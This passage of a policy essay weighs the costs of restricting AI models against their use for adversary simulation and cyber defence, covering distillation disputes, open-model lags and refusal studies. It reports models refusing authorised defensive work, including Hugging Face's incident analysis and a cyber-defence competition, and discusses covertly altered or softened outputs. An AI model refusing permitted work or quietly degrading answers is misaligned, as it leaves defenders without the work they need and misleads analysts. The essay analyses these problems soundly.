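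China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* says that the American companies face accusations of training their own models on other people's data without permission.

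The American response has so far relied more on technical defences than on penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" if distillation crossed into theft. By mid-October the government had not added any company to the list for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

The advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious accounts and behaviour, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would be dangerous in adversary simulation. An institute that opens a new account and runs one crisis 1,000 times overnight could look like a distiller. If the provider blocks the institute, it will notice and can complain, but if the provider quietly alters the answers, the institute might unknowingly use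 them to brief a minister on how a simulated president behaves. A provider that hosts simulations should therefore refuse suspicious requests openly, even though this lets distillers know they have been caught.

The technical defences seem to be slowing Chinese developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Even so, on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

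An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was only one of several factors, including better engineering and model design. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

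The abilities the agencies list are mostly programming, reasoning and running software agents, and none of this concerns simulated leaders. The dispute shows that determined companies can collect answers on a very large scale despite a ban, and that defences can make this much harder. It doesn't show how accurately a distilled copy of a simulated person would behave.

### Independent reproduction

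A rival may be able to match a model's abilities without copying anything. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a WIRED article about the June order against Fable and Mythos, the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that other companies' models would match the pair's hacking abilities within months, and open models slightly later. Anthropic's Logan Graham had said in April that the world should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

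Governments can delay the reproduction of a model by restricting chips, and developers can do so by keeping their techniques secret. The delay may be considerable for a large general model. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The data centres that lose its business would bear part of the cost.

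Restricting chips hardly delays anyone who wants to simulate an adversary, because the simulation needs so little computing. A rival trying to reproduce an agency's simulation of a president would mainly need comparable private evidence, which it might get from its own spies rather than from the agency.

### How far open models trail

Restricting closed models protects against a dangerous ability only until open models acquire it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests of ability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

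Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, has no newer general estimate but includes two for particular abilities. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where the leading open model was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Schneier's prediction for open models therefore looks roughly right.

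The size of the lag also depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares an open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. By this measure, an open model can be only a few months behind and still score well below the best closed model. In June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind with a score of 51 on a widely used index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

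None of these figures measures a lag in simulation. The general indexes combine tests in subjects such as science and programming. Park's results with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a model can improve greatly at those without getting better at imitating people.

When an ability barely improves, a lag in months means very little. Suppose the best closed model matched 68.9% of people's answers in 2024 and the best one in 2026 matched 69.4%, which are close to Park's numbers. By yaroslavvb's method, an open model released in 2026 that scored 68.8% would be two years behind, while one that scored 69.0% would not be behind at all. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to matter to anyone who uses a simulation.

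A better comparison would give open and closed models the same data about the same people and measure how accurately each predicts their answers to new questions. It would also allow fine-tuning, which anyone can do with an open model but only some providers permit on closed ones. Park's most accurate survey predictions and Jung and An's best predictions of headline clicks both came from fine-tuned open-weight models, so open models may already be ahead for some kinds of simulation.

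## What restrictions cost defensive research

Defenders obey access rules more reliably than attackers do, so a restriction that attackers can bypass may still stop defensive work. How much it stops depends on the kind of access each defender needs.

| Defender | What the work requires | Most damaging restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | A model on an isolated network that will play living leaders | Limits on who may hold the weights |
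| Wargamers | Foreign officers as players, and freedom to change a move and rerun | Rules based on nationality |
| Counter-extremism trainers | A convincing recruiter, usually from an ordinary chatbot | Refusals |
| Cyber defenders who model attackers | Permission to submit real attack commands and hackers' notes | Refusals |
| Outside researchers who test simulations | Many runs of one unchanging model, and the right to publish | Secrecy |

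Trainers need no secret information and little computing power, but if a chatbot refused to play a recruiter, probably few of them could set up an open-weight model instead. Outside researchers need a model that stays the same so they can tell whether a different result comes from a new persona or from an update to the model.

### Modelling hackers and testing policies

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, runs the ReSCIND programme to find psychological weaknesses in hackers that defenders can exploit. As part of it, Hans, Gurney and colleagues looked for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain (*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, 2025). They expected a loss-averse intruder to put extra effort into keeping existing access.

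The data came from 17 security professionals who spent two days attacking a mock company network and kept notes as they worked. GPT-4o split the notes into separate actions and picked out those meant to preserve access, such as altering the login process. Participants used about 14 such techniques each. Those who reported being less willing to take risks used more of them. Each point lower on the questionnaire's scale was associated with 4.4 more techniques.

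That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the statistical model as a whole was not (p = 0.133). Answers to the questions closest to loss aversion, which tested whether people choose differently when the same option is described as a loss, predicted nothing. The study offers weak evidence that cautious hackers protect their access, far less than would be needed to build a usable simulation of one.

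If the finding held up, a defender could threaten a cautious intruder's access so that he wasted time protecting it. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes traps of this kind, including planted passwords and a well-protected file of little value. A related paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), describes a program that updates its assessment of the attacker during the attack. Each time he persists with a target that isn't worth the effort, the program raises its estimate of how strongly past effort influences him.

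Hans and colleagues used a hosted model and had too little data to fine-tune one themselves, so restricting access to model weights would not have affected them. But if the provider had refused to process hackers' notes, they would have had to abandon the study or switch to an open-weight model.

Policymakers could use simulated adversaries too. In the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, David Bray proposes a standing team of people and AI systems that would simulate how hostile states and other groups might exploit every American technology policy before the government issues it. Bray's examples include Russia, which sold rocket engines abroad by advertising that they came with fewer restrictions than American technology, and China, which responded to chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium.

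Bray thinks such a team could have predicted China's response. Current models' training data probably covers that response, so a fair test would need a new draft rule. The team would also need unusual access to a model. Draft rules are confidential, which is a reason to avoid a provider that logs questions. A filter could also misclassify a question about how Iran might evade the rule as a request for help with smuggling.

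Such a team could have examined the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five U.S. senators warned that unpredictable restrictions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models. They noted that one blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, but someone should have asked before the order whether foreign customers would switch to Chinese models.

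### Mistakes that outsiders can catch

Secrecy excludes many of the people who might notice that a simulation is wrong. An unexplained discrepancy in the ReSCIND study shows why their scrutiny matters. Hans and colleagues report 14 degrees of freedom for a regression with four predictors on 17 people, but such a regression leaves only 12, and 14 would require 19 people. The discrepancy may be harmless, but in a study this small, two extra people could change whether a result is statistically significant.

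Any reader of the published paper can find this discrepancy, but nobody outside the CIA can check the agency's simulated leaders in this way. Staff with security clearance can check some of the work, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the simulation. The outside specialists who reviewed the George Mason wargame found its Russia far too logical, which its designers had not intended.

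The senators asked the administration whether independent experts could help benchmark advanced models, and under what legal authority. To benchmark an adversary simulation, those experts would need the persona prompt and some of the data as well as the general model.

### Dependence on what a provider will answer

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reported that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The requests contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

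The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. Their analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The refusals delayed them and limited their choice of model, though they did not report the length of the delay.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that AI models refused 12.2% of requests in 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The refusal rate was 6.6% for an open-source model and 19.5% for one with a strong focus on safety. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same without those words. The difference persisted even when users said they were authorised.

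Military users face similar variation. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about lawful military conduct. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 answered nearly all of them, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories and one of Alibaba's Qwen models refused questions about the law of neutrality. These models are now old, and a multiple-choice question about the law is very different from a request to play a hostile general. Still, the results suggest that whether a wargame works can depend on which supplier's model it uses.

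Refusals would do extra harm in simulations because they can distort the results. Suppose a president would make a nuclear threat in 300 of 1,000 runs, but the model refuses to write half of those threats and the software discards the refused runs. The analyst then sees 150 threats in 850 runs, or about 18% instead of 30%. In this case, the analyst can at least notice that runs are missing. If the model softens the threats instead of refusing, no runs are missing, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the president is cautious.

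Counter-extremism trainers know how recruiters talk, so they would more easily notice if a model softened the character. But a simulated recruiter that keeps breaking off to recommend a helpline is useless for practice, and the trainer may have no other model to use.

### The security experts' letter

The June order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and security experts published a protest two days later. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group, and more than 40 people had signed by that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). By the next day over 100 had signed, including people from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, 2026).

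The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind. They wanted the government to lift the order and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. One of them, Chris Wysopal, asks in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* whether a restriction reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer".

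The signatories know the work well, but many also depend on these tools commercially, and the reported parts of the letter contain no estimate of the damage. If attackers can easily switch to another model, as the signatories argue, many defenders can too, and the order hinders both sides little. It hinders defenders more than attackers only if something else keeps defenders from switching, such as a contract, an employer's ban on Chinese software, or refusals by every approved model.

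Newer models are not reliably better at imitating people, so the claim that attackers can switch models applies very well to simulation, but the claim that defenders lose their best tool applies poorly. A wargamer who lost Fable could use an older model and get a similar simulation of Russia. A rule that made every American provider refuse to play hostile leaders would do much more harm, because the wargamer would have to use an open-weight model or stop.

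Some problems remained after the government lifted the order. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and another signatory, complains in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Fable's stricter filter now passes many ordinary programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

When a provider sends a programmer's request to a weaker model, the programmer gets a somewhat worse answer. Switching models during a simulation could ruin an experiment. If the provider switched whenever a simulated president became threatening, the calm replies would come from one model and the threatening ones from another, and an analyst could mistake the difference between the models for the president's psychology.

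### Foreign experts and the comparison with biology

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export rules obstruct this work. Under the deemed export rule, an American tester may need a licence to show a foreign colleague a model's unpublished instructions for making a controlled toxin. A licence can take a month or more, but developers try to finish testing within weeks. Developers can delay the release, exclude foreign testers or risk prosecution.

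Under an exception in Commerce Department rules, developers need no licence to share some of this information with people from the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's stricter rules for military agents have no such exception. Both departments can grant authorisations lasting several years, so developers would not have to apply for each disclosure.

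Bloomfield and colleagues also think the rules give developers a reason to test their models carefully, since a developer may be liable for releasing controlled information through a public model. They therefore want to keep the controls but exempt approved testing organisations that screen staff, keep records and accept audits. Moussouris's experience suggests governments can make such exceptions. She helped renegotiate an international control on hacking software that, as first written, would have required licences for urgent information-sharing during cyberattacks.

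Most of the legal problem doesn't apply to simulation, because export controls rarely cover a simulated person's opinions. Developers therefore don't need licences to discuss most simulations with foreigners. They also lack the incentive that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, since export law gives them no reason to test how well a model imitates a minister.

Simulation research depends on foreign experts, as virology does, but the problem is harder to solve. A Canadian virologist can often replace a Russian one, but the best reviewer for a simulation of Russia's government may be a Russian official who fled last year. An exemption limited to people from friendly countries would exclude him. The agency would have good reason to worry that he might still be loyal to Moscow. It could let him judge selected answers without seeing the evidence behind them, though even the answers might reveal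 something.

A defence ministry can easily provide registration papers and dedicated compliance staff, but this is difficult for small institutions, such as a university department with two researchers. Delays matter more in a crisis than in ordinary research. If access takes a month to arrange, a simulation of how a neighbour will interpret next week's naval exercise will come too late to be useful.

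### The case for controlled settings

None of this means defenders need unrestricted access. Intelligence analysts already work on isolated networks, and a police force could let its trainers use an approved simulation without giving them the underlying files. Providers with vetted-user programmes already relax some refusals for people they have checked. In May 2026, 35 House members wrote to the National Cyber Director asking him to "expand controlled defensive access" to advanced models, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

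Hugging Face likewise said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before any attack. The advice is sound, but defenders can follow it only because someone has published the weights of a capable model. If governments managed to restrict open-weight models, defenders would need guaranteed access to an alternative.

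Controlled settings work least well for outside researchers. If a researcher can run a simulation in a secure room but can't publish the prompt, readers can't repeat the test. But publishing a simulator also gives attackers working software they can adapt to their own targets, along with a list of its known faults.

### One researcher's reasons for publishing

Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated a company of 100 employees. In most runs, one of them was a "mole", an insider secretly trying to get data out. The others read messages in five chat channels and could name colleagues they suspected. Some moles were instructed to be cautious and unremarkable. Ferrel predicted in writing that moles would attract more suspicion than innocent employees. In the main comparison, no colleagues suspected the median mole, while two suspected the median innocent employee.

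Ferrel released the simulator, scenarios and records, and gave three reasons why this would help defenders more than attackers.

One reason was that the result is an observation about detection methods and contains no attack code or new evasion technique. This is fair for the finding, since spies already know to behave normally, but less convincing for the software. Someone planning to steal data could rewrite the mole's instructions, run the simulated company 100 times and keep the version that drew the least suspicion.

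Another reason was that the result may not apply to real companies. Communication in the simulation was far more evenly spread than in an archive of emails from the energy company Enron. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely concentrated), the simulation scored 0.213 and the archive 0.730. Ferrel had decided beforehand that a gap above 0.10 would rule out claims about real organisations. If the result doesn't transfer, it is useless to both security teams and spies, so this reason lowers the stakes of publishing without favouring either side.

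Ferrel also argued that defenders need the result more, because companies already use systems that pool employees' suspicions and don't realise how fragile these systems are. The experiment does not show that fragility, because all the moles in the headline comparison came from runs in which employees did not share their suspicions. Half of those moles also had no instructions to be careful, so the comparison can't separate the effect of caution from the effect of being a mole.

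This flaw is a good argument for publishing, since readers can find it only because Ferrel described the design in detail. A competent programmer could build a similar simulation, since this one used an existing open-source framework and an open-weight model on a single graphics card. Withholding the files would therefore have delayed a determined attacker only briefly, which is a stronger defence of the release than the three reasons Ferrel gave.

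That defence would not apply to every simulator. Ferrel invented the company and its staff, but a simulation of a real official might contain his medical history or an exile's testimony, which an outsider could not easily rebuild. Its owner could publish the test method and scores but withhold the personal data. Readers would then have to take the scores on trust unless the owner let an independent team repeat the test.

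### When a restriction is worth its cost

A simple formula can show what the decision depends on. Let *M* be the harm a restriction would prevent if attackers had no substitute, *s* the share who find one, and *L* the defensive value lost. Attackers with a substitute do their harm anyway, so:

net benefit = (1 − *s*)*M* − *L*

If *M* is 100 and *L* is 40, the restriction does more good than harm only if *s* is below 0.6. At *s* = 0.5 it has a net benefit of 10, and at *s* = 0.8 it has a net loss of 20. In general, *s* must be below 1 − *L*/*M*, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *M*. If the restriction harms defenders more than the greatest harm it could prevent, it never does more good than harm.

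The share *s* should be weighted by harm. Suppose nine attackers in ten have no substitute, but the tenth, a state-backed firm that would do 70% of the damage, does have one. Then *s* is 0.7, and with the same *M* and *L* the restriction results in a loss of 10 even though it stops nine attackers in ten.

Defenders also find substitutes, so *L* counts only what they lose after switching. If the model was worth 100 to them and substitutes preserve a share *d* of that value, *L* is (1 − *d*) × 100. With *M* also at 100, the net benefit becomes 100 × (*d* − *s*), so the restriction has a net benefit only if defenders replace a larger share of what they lose than attackers do. Hugging Face replaced its blocked models quickly because it had its own servers and could use a Chinese model, but many government offices could not have done the same.

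No one has measured these quantities for adversary simulation. No attack is known to have depended on an accurate simulation, so *M* is a guess. The published lags between open and closed models don't measure simulation, so they can't be used to estimate *s*. The refusal studies count how often models refuse defenders' requests, but *L* depends on what the defenders would have achieved. Even with good estimates, someone would still have to decide how much preventing one blackmail attempt is worth compared with a better wargame.

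The formula can still show why different systems should be treated differently. The next table uses illustrative values, keeping *M* at 100 and *L* at 40 and changing only *s*.

| System | Share of harm with a substitute (*s*) | Net benefit of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Leader simulation built on intercepted calls | 0.1 | 50 |
| Leader simulation built on public speeches | 0.8 | −20 |
| Public chatbot that can play any leader | 0.9 | −30 |

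A public chatbot has many substitutes, and restricting it would affect very many harmless users, so its real *L* could be much higher than 40. A narrower rule, such as refusing help with explicit blackmail, would greatly lower *L*. It would also lower *M*, because blackmailers could get around it by asking only how the target would react.

For the simulation built on intercepted calls, *s* is low because few attackers could obtain the calls. *M* should also include the damage to intelligence sources if the simulation leaked. The agency keeps its own access, so *L* is mainly the loss of outside checks and cooperation with allies. With *s* at 0.1, the restriction is worthwhile until *L* reaches 90. *L* could get that high if the simulation misjudged a leader during a crisis and an ally's analysts, who would have spotted the mistake, never saw the simulation.
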